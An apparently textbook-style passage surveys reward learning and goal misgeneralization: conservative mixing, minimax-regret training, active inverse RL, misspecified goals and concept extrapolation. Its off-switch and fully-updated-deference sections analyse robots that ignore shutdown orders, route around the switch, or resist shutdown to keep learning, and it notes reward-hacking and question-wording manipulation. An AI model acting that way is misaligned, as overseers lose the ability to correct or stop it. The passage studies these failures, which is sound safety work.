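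The result is encouraging, but it covers only one game and one ambiguity, and ACE was a proprietary algorithm when the paper appeared. Armstrong and colleagues did not test an agent that received real rewards for moved coins, so it is hard to say how many of the remaining failures were due to poor skill at the game.

### Conservative mixing

Averaging works in CoinRun because the agent can often pick up the coin on its way to the right. But when two goals compete for the same resources, an average can favour one of them completely. Suppose the goal of an AI trained on videos of happy people could be either to make people happy (R₁) or to make videos of happy people (R₂). The AI has ten hours, and in each hour it can make one person happy or produce three videos.

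A *conservative mix* maximizes log R₁ + log R₂ instead of the average. The table uses natural logarithms.

| Hours spent on people | R₁ | R₂ | Average | log R₁ + log R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 | −∞ |
| 9 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 3.30 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 10 | 4.32 |
| 1 | 1 | 27 | 14 | 3.30 |
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 15 | −∞ |

The average is highest when the AI makes only videos, because videos are quicker to produce. The conservative mix divides the time equally. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, no amount of success at one goal can make up for neglecting the other entirely. Changing the units doesn't affect the order, since counting the videos in pairs would subtract log 2 from every row, but it would change the averages a great deal.

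The zero points matter. If the designer added 100 to every video score, the AI would spend all ten hours on people, because the video score could no longer come near zero. Worst-case planning in inverse reward design has a similar difficulty.

This caution also means that half the time goes to a goal nobody intended. With ten candidates that competed in the same way, the intended goal would get only a tenth of the time. If satisfying one goal even partly means failing completely at the other, every option scores minus infinity, and the scores can't be used to choose between them. Conservative mixing is therefore best suited to a short list of compatible goals, or to the period before somebody can answer a question.

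### Training on the levels with the most regret

If designers can generate training levels, they can look for levels that distinguish the candidate goals during training instead of waiting for them to appear. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* explains why ordinary training makes poor use of these levels when they are rare. In its example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese, which is in the top left corner in 99% of the training levels. A policy that goes to the cheese always earns 1. A policy that always goes to the corner earns 1 in those levels and at worst 0 in the rest, so it averages at least 0.99.

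Training never reaches the best score exactly. If it can stop anywhere within 0.02 of the best score, it may stop at the policy that goes to the corner. The paper's first theorem shows more generally that, when rewards lie between 0 and 1, at least one acceptable policy pursues the proxy if the fraction of levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal is no larger than the allowed shortfall. The theorem doesn't establish how likely training is to find that policy, which depends on inductive biases.

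*Minimax-regret training* adds an opponent that chooses the levels where the policy's regret is greatest. The corner policy has no regret when the cheese is in the corner, but a regret of 1 when the cheese is elsewhere, so the opponent would show it only levels of the latter kind. The robustness theorem follows in three steps:

1. The policy can see which level it is in, so a single policy can do as well as possible in every level. Its regret is 0 everywhere.
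2. The lowest possible worst-case regret is therefore 0, and a policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε in every level.
3. Its average regret is then at most ε for any mixture of those levels, including the mixture it meets after training.

The researchers tested the idea in three grid worlds. In one, the cheese was usually in the corner, and in another it was usually on a dish. The third was a version of keys and chests in which most training levels had three keys and ten chests, but the test levels had ten keys and three chests. They used two kinds of opponent: a simpler one that stores levels with high estimated regret and returns to them, and a more advanced one, called ACCEL, that also makes small edits to the stored levels.

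Ordinary training on random levels misgeneralized in the corner and key worlds until about 10% of training levels were distinguishing cases. In the dish world, 1% was enough. In the corner world, every regret-based method generalized correctly at 1%, and some did so at lower rates. With a program that calculated the highest possible reward in each level, ACCEL generalized well in all three worlds at every positive rate tested, down to one level in 100,000.

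Real training seldom has such a program. The usual substitute estimates regret by comparing the agent's recent rewards in a level with the most it has earned there. In the key world, this made ACCEL perform worse than ordinary training. The agent rarely earned a high reward by chance in levels with many keys and few chests, so its best result there was far below what was possible. The regret estimates for these levels were therefore too low, and the opponent skipped the levels from which the agent would have learned most.

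An opponent that only stores levels also can't help if levels that distinguish the candidate goals never come up. ACCEL succeeded even then, but only when its edits could create such levels. That requires designers to allow edits that change the relevant feature, though they don't need to know which feature it is.

This method uses the reward itself to decide between the candidate goals. Wrong rewards in unusual levels would therefore do more damage than under ordinary training, because the search would find them. If the parcel robot could earn extra reward in one level by showing the camera a photograph, the opponent would keep choosing that level until the robot learned to do this.

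### Choosing where to watch an expert

A learner that watches an expert can also look for distinguishing cases by choosing the environments in which the expert performs. Some environments are much more informative than others. Watching the parcel chute at a second set of odds separates the rewards for the hall and the cellar, but at odds of 52:48, the chute's value differs from its value at even odds by only 0.02 times the gap between the rewards. An error of 0.01 in that difference causes an error of 0.5 in the estimated gap. At odds of 90:10, the same error causes an error of only 0.025 in the gap.

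*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Victor Villin and colleagues, turns this into a method. The learner first watches the expert in each available environment in turn, until its estimate of the rewards is good enough to guide its choices. It then repeatedly picks the environment that would reveal most about the parts of the reward function it still knows least about. The central inequality is

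loss in environment P < g(P) × β²

Here the loss is the reward the learner would give up in P by planning with its estimated reward function. The number g(P) measures how much the learner could still learn from P relative to what it already knows, and β measures the remaining uncertainty in the estimate. The learner may lose most in the environment with the largest g(P), so that environment is also the best one to watch next.

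After the initial phase, the largest loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations, and the rate doesn't depend on how many environments there are. In an environment outside the set, some error may remain however long the expert performs, because no available environment can reveal certain differences between reward functions. Only a better selection of environments would reduce that error.

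Villin and colleagues tested the method with a simulated expert in 100 random mazes, each with up to three reachable goal squares. A version without the initial phase did as well after 20 demonstrations as a learner that cycled through the mazes did after 100. The full method caught up with the version without the initial phase after about 60 demonstrations. The theory requires the initial phase, but in practice the phase seems to be longer than necessary.

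The learner often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. These mazes are informative because the simulated expert moves at random when all the squares it can reach have the same reward, so the learner can infer equal rewards from random movement.

Choosing mattered most when some environments were unusual. The researchers built sets of ten environments, collected 100 demonstrations, and measured the largest loss over 1,000 unfamiliar environments.

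| How the learner chose environments | Uniformly different set | Unevenly different set |
|---|---|---|
| Most informative, without an initial phase | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| Most informative, after an initial phase | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| Each in turn | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| One environment throughout | 0.182 | 0.244 |

When the environments all differed from one another by about the same amount, watching in several was much better than watching in one, but how the learner chose them hardly mattered. In sets where the differences were uneven, choosing well reduced the loss by about a third compared with using each environment in turn.

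The environments were small, and the expert behaved exactly as the learner's model assumed. The theory allows for an expert who departs from the model, but with an extra error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the best behaviour. The method also has to find a good policy for every environment it uses, which would take a lot of computation for a large set.

### What each method needs

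These methods obtain the missing information from different places, and a designer's circumstances will often rule some of them out.

| Method | New labels or rewards | Unlabelled new cases | Control of the environment | A person who can answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Knows what it knows" learning | One answer for each abstention | No | No | Whenever the learner abstains |
| DivDis | A few labels, sometimes one | Yes | No | Once, after training |
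| ACE in CoinRun | One choice between two pictures | Yes | No | Once, after exploration |
| Conservative mixing | None | Only to find the candidates | No | No |
| Minimax-regret training | Correct rewards in unusual levels | No | Yes | No |
| Active inverse reinforcement learning | Expert demonstrations | No | Yes | An expert, throughout |

A hospital that buys an X-ray classifier can't control which patients it sees, but it has plenty of unlabelled images and a radiologist who could label a few, so DivDis or ACE would suit it. A company with a good simulator could use minimax-regret training if it trusts the simulator's rewards. An agent that has to act before anyone can reply can only abstain or hedge, and abstaining is not always safe. For example, a self-driving car that stops in the middle of a motorway could cause a crash.

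The methods that consult a person also require that person to judge correctly the case that distinguishes the goals. An engineer can't separate "the code is correct" from "the engineer would say it is correct" by labelling more code, because the engineer's label will always match the second goal. The engineer could choose between the two goals directly, as the person in CoinRun chose between two pictures. But a fair example of the difference would need a bug that the engineer can't see, so the learner would have to point out the bug when it asked the question.

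## Theory and experiments on a missing intended concept

Asking a person to choose between candidate goals works only if the intended goal is one of them. It may be missing because the learner cannot represent it, or because flawed feedback has ruled it out. The designer's concept may also have no settled meaning in the new situation, in which case no candidate is correct. These problems need different fixes. A robot that cannot detect rain needs another sensor, and a robot that learned from wrong labels needs better labels. If a company has never settled what counts as delivery, someone may have to decide whether a parcel in a shared locker has been delivered.

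### Belief settles on the least wrong candidate

Suppose a company wants its parcels to stay dry, but its robot cannot tell whether a doormat lies under a roof. Seven mats in ten do, so a parcel left on the mat earns a reward 70% of the time. The robot considers two explanations:

- The company wants parcels on the mat, and the camera misses one delivery in ten. This predicts a reward rate of 0.9.
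- The company wants the customer to be at home when the parcel arrives. Customers are at home 60% of the time and the robot cannot tell when, so this predicts a rate of 0.6.

Both are false. After 100 deliveries and 70 rewards, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favour of "at home" by

(0.6 ÷ 0.9)⁷⁰ × (0.4 ÷ 0.1)³⁰ ≈ 540,000

If the two explanations seemed equally likely at first, the robot now assigns odds of 540,000 to 1 in favor of the false one. Even if it had started with odds of a million to one against "at home", the two would have become equally likely after about 105 deliveries.

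More experience might not help. Suppose the robot starts delivering only in the evening, when everybody is at home. The first unrewarded parcel rules out the explanation "at home", and the robot becomes certain of the other false explanation.

In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk proved more generally that, under fairly mild conditions, belief concentrates on the candidates closest to the truth as observations accumulate, even if none of them is true. Closeness is measured by the excess bits per observation from the description-length account of learning, where fewer bits mean a closer candidate. "At home" has an excess of about 0.03 bits per delivery and "on the mat" about 0.22. Over 100 deliveries the difference is roughly 19 bits, which gives the same odds of 540,000 to 1. If two wrong candidates are equally close, as 0.4 and 0.6 are when the true rate is 0.5, the odds between them fluctuate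 without settling.

The candidate that best predicts the training data is the least wrong, but it may not be the least harmful to act on. The odds between two candidates also don't show whether either fits the data well. If the true rate were 0.6, 70 or more rewards in 100 deliveries would occur about one time in 40. The robot could therefore be almost certain of "at home" while having only a mild reason to suspect that this candidate was wrong. After 1,000 deliveries and 700 rewards, the mismatch would be more than six standard deviations, but the robot would detect it only if it checked the fit.

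### Confidence and the off switch

A robot that is unsure what its owner wants has a reason to let her stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models this mathematically. Suppose a plan is equally likely to be worth −40 or 60 to her, and she knows which. If the robot goes ahead, the plan is worth 10 on average. If it lets her decide, she will block the bad plan and allow the good one, for an average of 30. But if the robot is sure the plan is worth 60, letting her decide can't improve on that, and it lowers the average to 54 if she mistakenly blocks good plans one time in ten.

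A robot that is certain of a false explanation therefore no longer has a reason to defer. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines what happens when a robot can't represent everything its owner cares about. In the paper's model, the owner gives an order at each step, and the robot uses the orders to estimate how much weight she gives to various features. It then takes the action that is best according to that estimate. If the robot has the right features and knows how often its owner makes mistakes, acting on its average estimate does at least as well as obeying every order, and better if she is imperfect.

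A robot's advantage over blind obedience can disappear if it lacks features the person cares about. In simulations where the person cared about ten features, robots missing some of them obeyed too rarely and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than they would have with the correct set, but still learned to do better than a blindly obedient robot.

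An example from Milli and colleagues shows why a missing feature leads to disobedience. A robot describes three actions by two features, with values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The last action is best if the weights it gives the features have a positive sum, and the first is best if the sum is negative. No weights make the middle action the single best choice. Suppose the actions are three places to leave a parcel, and the owner orders the middle one because only that place is dry. The robot can't represent dryness, so it treats her order as a mistake.

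The same fact provides a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally. For each order, it finds the weights that best explain that order alone and checks whether the ordered action is the best one under those weights. With a full set of features it nearly always is, so too many failures suggest that features are missing, and the robot then keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

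In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) objected that the test depends on other parts of the robot working properly. ("CIRL" stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot tries to maximize a person's reward without knowing what that reward is.) Suppose a programming error makes the robot treat a good action and a bad one as the same action. Whenever the person chooses the good one, the robot records that she did what it predicted. It passes the test perfectly and performs the bad action from then on.

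### A reward function with the wrong sign

Carey also constructed games in which a robot ignores an order to shut down. The robot doesn't know the value of a parameter θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. One path is worth 2 − 52θ to the person and another is worth 1. The robot has the correct formula in 90% of cases. In the other 10%, a programmer has reversed a sign, so the robot calculates 2 + 52θ.

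With the faulty formula, the first path looks better whatever θ is. In the 5% of cases where the formula is faulty and θ is 1, the robot takes that path and the person loses 50. Even if every other case earned the maximum of 2, the average would be

0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6

An off switch doesn't help if the robot can choose whether to obey it. The robot may learn something about θ from an order to shut down, but the faulty formula makes carrying on look better for both values of θ. The robot is unsure whether the path is worth 2 or 54 and doesn't consider its true value, −50.

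Carey then considered a robot with a built-in rule that makes it shut down when ordered. The person can now send it along the safe path and shut it down if it disobeys. This earns 1 when the formula is correct and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. But the problem returns if the faulty robot can find a route that avoids the place where the switch works. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when nothing is wrong. Giving it exactly the reward it would have earned by continuing works if avoiding the switch slightly reduces its reward, but fails if avoiding the switch slightly increases it.

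Carey recommends a small, separate shutdown module that programmers can check thoroughly, so that the switch doesn't depend on the robot having the right candidate goals. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* replies that any method can fail if implemented wrongly, although some are more fragile than others. The reply is fair to the framework as a theory. But people want an off switch mainly for when something has gone wrong, so a switch that works only when the rest of the system is correct gives little protection.

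### Fully updated deference

A robot may lose its reason to defer even without a programming error. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes an AI that considers several goals possible and believes that people know which one is correct. Suppose two goals, A and B, remain equally likely, and people are approaching the off switch. The values in the table are invented for illustration.

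| Option | Value if A is correct | Value if B is correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue a compromise between A and B | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Shut down and let people pursue the correct goal | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Avoid shutdown, study people until the correct goal is clear, then pursue it | 95 | 95 | 95 |

If only the first two options existed, the AI would shut down, even though people are less capable than it is. The last option removes its reason to do so. The AI can resist before it finishes learning, because it can already foresee that it will be able to learn. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that the researchers behind the off-switch game had themselves noted that an agent with other sources of the same information might disable its switch, learn what it needs, and only then decide.

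Arbital explains why it wouldn't help to make the AI believe that it can't learn the correct goal by watching people. The AI defers because it expects people to behave differently depending on which goal is correct, and if they do, it can learn from their behaviour. If no observation could settle which goal is correct, the AI would act on the average of the remaining goals, just as if that average were its fixed goal.

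*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) uses a joke to show how this relates to a missing concept. An AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, and is unsure only about the colour. It may ask people which colour they prefer and take their answers into account, but no answer will stop it from making paperclips.

Defenders of the approach reply that this is a problem with the candidate set. If the candidates include the intended goal and the AI interprets people's behaviour correctly, it may be right to refuse to shut down after learning everything, just as caring parents don't obey every demand a toddler makes in a temper. Critics can accept this and still object, because they wanted deference as a safeguard against a wrong candidate set, and it fails when the set is wrong.

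There is also disagreement about how soon the problem would arise. An AI with a very long future would have good reason to spend a long time learning before it did anything irreversible. People also state many of their wishes outright, so it is hard to see how a reasonable learner could miss, for example, that they don't want to be murdered. But learning for longer helps only if the candidate goals the AI considers include one close to the intended goal. Otherwise, more evidence makes it more confident in the least wrong candidate.

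These arguments apply to agents that keep explicit probabilities for different goals. Ordinary training doesn't require agents to do this, so the arguments are more a warning about one proposed design than a prediction about current systems.

### Detecting a missing feature on a robot arm

A learner can avoid false confidence by checking how well its best candidate goal explains the data. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) built this check into a seven-joint robot arm. In their example, a person keeps pushing the arm down because she wants it to carry cups close to the table. The robot's candidate goals don't include distance from the table, so none explains her pushes.

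The method assumes that people usually choose actions with a low cost according to their own goal:

P(action | goal, β) ∝ e^(−β × cost)

As in inverse reward design, β sets how competent the person is, and a β of 0 means she acts at random. Most earlier methods fixed β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues had the robot estimate it together with the goal.

Suppose that, under one candidate goal, pushing the arm down gives 2 units less reward than pushing it left. If the person pushes left nine times out of ten, the best-fitting β is about 1.1. If she pushes left five times out of ten, the best-fitting β is 0, so this goal doesn't help predict what she does. When the best-fitting β is close to 0 for every candidate, this is evidence that the robot's list of goals is missing something.

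Estimating β also limits the damage in the meantime. When β is near 0, her pushes are about equally likely under every candidate goal, so they hardly change the robot's beliefs about the goal. A robot with a high fixed β would treat the same pushes as strong evidence for whichever candidate fitted them least badly.

Bobu and colleagues applied the method to recorded demonstrations and to live corrections in a user study, and describe the results as promising. The tasks involved only moving the robot's arm, with a few candidate features. A low β could also mean that the person is clumsy, which calls for patience rather than a new feature. The robot might tell the two cases apart by looking for a pattern in the pushes, but it would have to detect something it has no feature for.

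A longer list of features makes a missing one harder to detect. With enough features, some combination will explain almost any single push, so the robot needs many varied pushes to rule out every combination. Milli and colleagues recommended giving robots extra features because the robots then err on the side of obedience. That advice still seems sound, but a robot that follows it will take longer to discover which features are still missing.

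### Wrong assumptions about a person's options

A robot with the right candidate goals can still reach the wrong conclusion if it misjudges what the person was able to do. Suppose a woman walks 30 metres through the garden to her door. The side gate, which would make the walk 10 metres, is locked, so her only alternative is to walk 50 metres along the road. Her choice is evidence that she likes short walks, but a robot that believes the gate is unlocked would infer that she likes long ones.

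If people take the route they prefer nine times out of ten, three such walks give odds of 729 to 1 for "short" when the robot knows about the lock, and the same odds for "long" when it doesn't.

Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan studied such errors in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021). They found that some kinds of mistake about a person's options made no difference on average, while others led the robot to believe the opposite of what it should have. A check on fit would not catch the mistake in the garden example, because "likes long walks" explains every walk well.

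### Teaching the missing feature

Once a robot detects that a feature is missing, a person has to supply it. Demonstrating the whole task again is inefficient, because each demonstration mixes the new feature with everything else the person cares about. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2021), by Andreea Bobu, Marius Wiggert and others, proposed teaching the feature more directly. The person guides the robot's arm from a position where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from high above the table down to its surface. The robot learns a new feature whose value falls along that path and adds it to its candidate goals.

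In experiments with a real robot arm and a user study in simulation, this approach needed less data than learning a whole reward function from demonstrations, and the learned rewards generalized better. It works for features that a person can recognize and vary by hand, and it requires the robot's raw input to contain the relevant information. For example, a person could not teach a robot about rain by guiding it if none of its sensors responded to water or roofs.

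### Feedback that rules out the intended goal

A learner that can represent the intended goal may still reject it because some of the feedback was wrong. If the learner treats every label as certain, a single wrong label rules out the intended goal. Allowing for mistakes helps, but how much it helps depends on whether the mistakes follow a pattern.

Suppose an engineer labels 1,000 pieces of code, and ten labels are wrong because of a kind of bug that she always overlooks. The learner assumes that any label has a 1% chance of being wrong, which happens to be accurate. "Whether the code is correct" predicts 990 of the labels, while "what the engineer would say" predicts all 1,000. Each wrong label favours the second goal by 0.99 to 0.01, so together they favour it by

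99¹⁰ ≈ 9 × 10¹⁹

or about 66 bits. The intended goal can win only if its description is at least that much shorter. With 10,000 labels and 100 mistakes of the same kind, it would have to be about 660 bits shorter.

Random mistakes are much less harmful. Suppose the ten errors have nothing in common. A goal that predicts them all has to list them, and specifying ten items out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits. That is 12 bits more than the list saves, so "whether the code is correct" remains the better explanation. An error rate alone is therefore weak evidence of whether the intended goal will remain the best explanation. The proofs about honest answers include a similar distinction between graders' predictable and random mistakes.

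In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview with Daniel Filan, Armstrong applies this reasoning to an AI trained on videos of happy people. The explanation that refers only to the videos always fits the training data best, because the videos are the data. Armstrong thinks "make people happy" would still rank fairly high, because a learner with a good model of the world would find people a far better explanation of the videos than stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. If designers could exclude explanations that refer only to the data, the best remaining one might be close to what they wanted.

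Armstrong says he strongly believes this but has not proved it. It suggests that a learner should keep some candidates that fit the evidence slightly worse than the best one, because keeping only the best would discard the intended goal. How much worse they can fit depends on how many systematic mistakes the feedback contains, which the learner can't tell from the feedback alone.

### Concepts that come apart

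Sometimes no amount of correct feedback would have been enough, because people had no settled answer. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of death. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the heart stopping. A stopped heart went together with permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain, so it made little difference which of these they used. A police AI that defined death as the heart stopping would arrest heart transplant surgeons for causing deaths, although their patients may be up and about the next day.

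Most human concepts describe a group of features that usually occur together. When those features separate, Franklin and colleagues call it *model splintering*. *Concept extrapolation* means extending the concept to the new conditions while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. For example, after transplants became possible, doctors mostly adopted brain death as the new definition of death. If future technology could rebuild a damaged brain, they would have to revise the definition again.

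The reward in CoinRun is ambiguous, but the designers already know that they want the coin. In contrast, a doctor in 1850 who defined death as a stopped heart had no opinion about transplant patients. A learner could find out what he meant by "death" in 1850 by questioning him, but he would have to decide how the word should apply in a modern hospital.

Armstrong gives temperature as an example from physics. People once used a single idea for how hot the air felt and for what made things melt or boil. One modern descendant of that idea is a physical quantity defined by how energy changes with entropy. Another is the sensation of warmth, which neuroscientists study. An old instruction to "keep the room at a pleasant temperature" might refer to either. Other physical concepts have only one plausible descendant. The definition of mass, for example, changed when relativity replaced Newton's physics,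 but Armstrong sees no serious rival to the new definition.

As a moral example, Armstrong imagines that Neanderthals had survived in large numbers. Human rights are fairly easy to apply today because a clear line separates humans from other animals. Neanderthals would have blurred that line, and they might not have valued everything that modern humans value. People could grant them every human right, only some, or a different set of rights. The original meaning of "human" wouldn't determine which option to choose, because nobody had to consider these options when the concept formed.

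### A formal version of splintering

In Armstrong's mathematical version, a model of the world consists of a set of features and the probabilities that connect them. A better model may add features. The learner then has to rewrite its old reward function in terms of the new features, while keeping the rewards the same in the old situations. The reward function splinters if several natural rewritings give different rewards in situations that could now arise.

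For example, a robot that records only whether a parcel is "at the customer's address" may later distinguish between "inside the building", "within the customer's reach" and "safe from thieves". At an ordinary house, all three might be true. In a block of flats with lockers across the street, a parcel can be safe from thieves without being inside the building, so the old reward function no longer determines what the robot should do.

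Much depends on what counts as "natural". In the interview, Filan points out that the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, gets longer almost every day. For any goal, one could invent a version that reverses when the record reaches a certain length, so every goal would be splintering all the time. Armstrong agrees that such versions always exist but would ignore them unless something in a person's behaviour pointed to a reversal. This is Goodman's "grue" problem, and Armstrong's answer, like Goodman's, relies on human judgement about which changes matter.

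Filan also questions the proposal to hedge between the possible versions of the goal. Somebody might want a high bank balance, or might want it high until the blockchain reaches a certain length and low afterwards. Once the blockchain is that long, the two versions are exact opposites and no action satisfies both. Armstrong accepts that a conservative mix can't handle opposites and describes it as a placeholder for something better. Hedging therefore depends on removing the absurd versions first.

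Asking people is also harder here, because the answer of someone with no settled view may depend on how the AI words the question. An AI that could predict the effect of each wording could choose its own goal by choosing how to ask. Armstrong suggests training the AI to recognize manipulative questions, but the concept of "manipulative" may also splinter.

### Can a procedure extend a concept safely?

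A more ambitious hope is that a fixed procedure could find a human concept inside a trained network and extend it safely to unfamiliar cases. Researchers call this *automated ontology identification*, an ontology being the set of concepts that a person or system uses to describe the world. One argument for its impossibility considers a network that predicts the results of plans, and a *reporter* that reads the network's internal activity to answer a question such as "is the diamond still in the vault?" The argument has four steps:

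1. People correctly answer the question for a set of easy cases, and the procedure uses their answers to find a reporter.
2. The reporter has to be safe, which means that it never says "yes" when the correct answer is "no". It also has to be useful, which means that it says "yes" to at least one case outside the easy set.
3. Every "yes" is therefore correct, so the new cases can join the easy set, and the procedure can run again.
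4. If the procedure can always find another useful reporter, it can stop only when no cases remain.

A limited set of easy answers would then settle every case, however strange. The researchers who made this argument consider that implausible, because how people adjust their concepts to strange cases depends on what they value. Suppose a surgical robot could turn a pet dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog would look healthy but would starve, because its body couldn't use ordinary food. A mirrored diamond would be as good as the original. To leave the dog alone but go ahead with the diamond, a procedure would need information about what people want from each, and the easy answers contained none.

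The researchers did not derive a formal contradiction, and readers found several weaknesses, including the demand for perfect safety. If each new "yes" had an independent 99% chance of being correct, a hundred of them would all be correct only 37% of the time. Combining several reporters would reduce errors if each made different mistakes, but reporters trained on the same answers may make the same ones.

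The procedure could also go on forever without covering every case. Suppose the question is whether an essay is about astrology, and each new reporter can ignore one more blank space at the end of the text. Every reporter counts as useful because it covers new cases, but none is any better at judging difficult essays. For cases like the mirrored dog, the reporter could instead answer "unclear". A planner that accepted only plans with a definite "yes" would then avoid such cases, so nobody would have to settle them.

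The most basic objection is that repetition can't create information. Any information in the last reporter must already follow from the easy answers and the procedure's assumptions. If those settle every case, the result is unsurprising. If they don't, the procedure will at some point fail to find another safe and useful reporter, and the last step of the argument assumes too much.

A simpler argument supports a firmer conclusion. If two possible concepts fit all the easy answers, a reporter that has to be safe under both can't answer "yes" in a case that distinguishes them, whatever procedure is used. The same reasoning rules out learning from examples with an absolute guarantee and no assumptions, since some odd concept always fits the data but gives a different answer for the next case. Ordinary learning still succeeds because it assumes that most of the odd concepts are false.

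With strong enough assumptions, a few cases can determine many others. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) proves one such result for concepts that depend on combinations of attributes. Suppose there are ten attributes, each present or absent, which gives 1,024 combinations. If attributes affect the concept only singly or in pairs, and the theorem's other conditions hold, then two models that learn equivalent features from the 56 combinations with at most two attributes present must have equivalent features for all 1,024.

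The theorem's extra information comes from the assumption that groups of more than two attributes have no effect of their own. Suppose the attributes are ten drugs and the concept is "safe for the patient". If three of the drugs are harmless alone and in pairs but fatal together, a learner could study all 56 combinations of at most two drugs without error and still approve the fatal combination of three.
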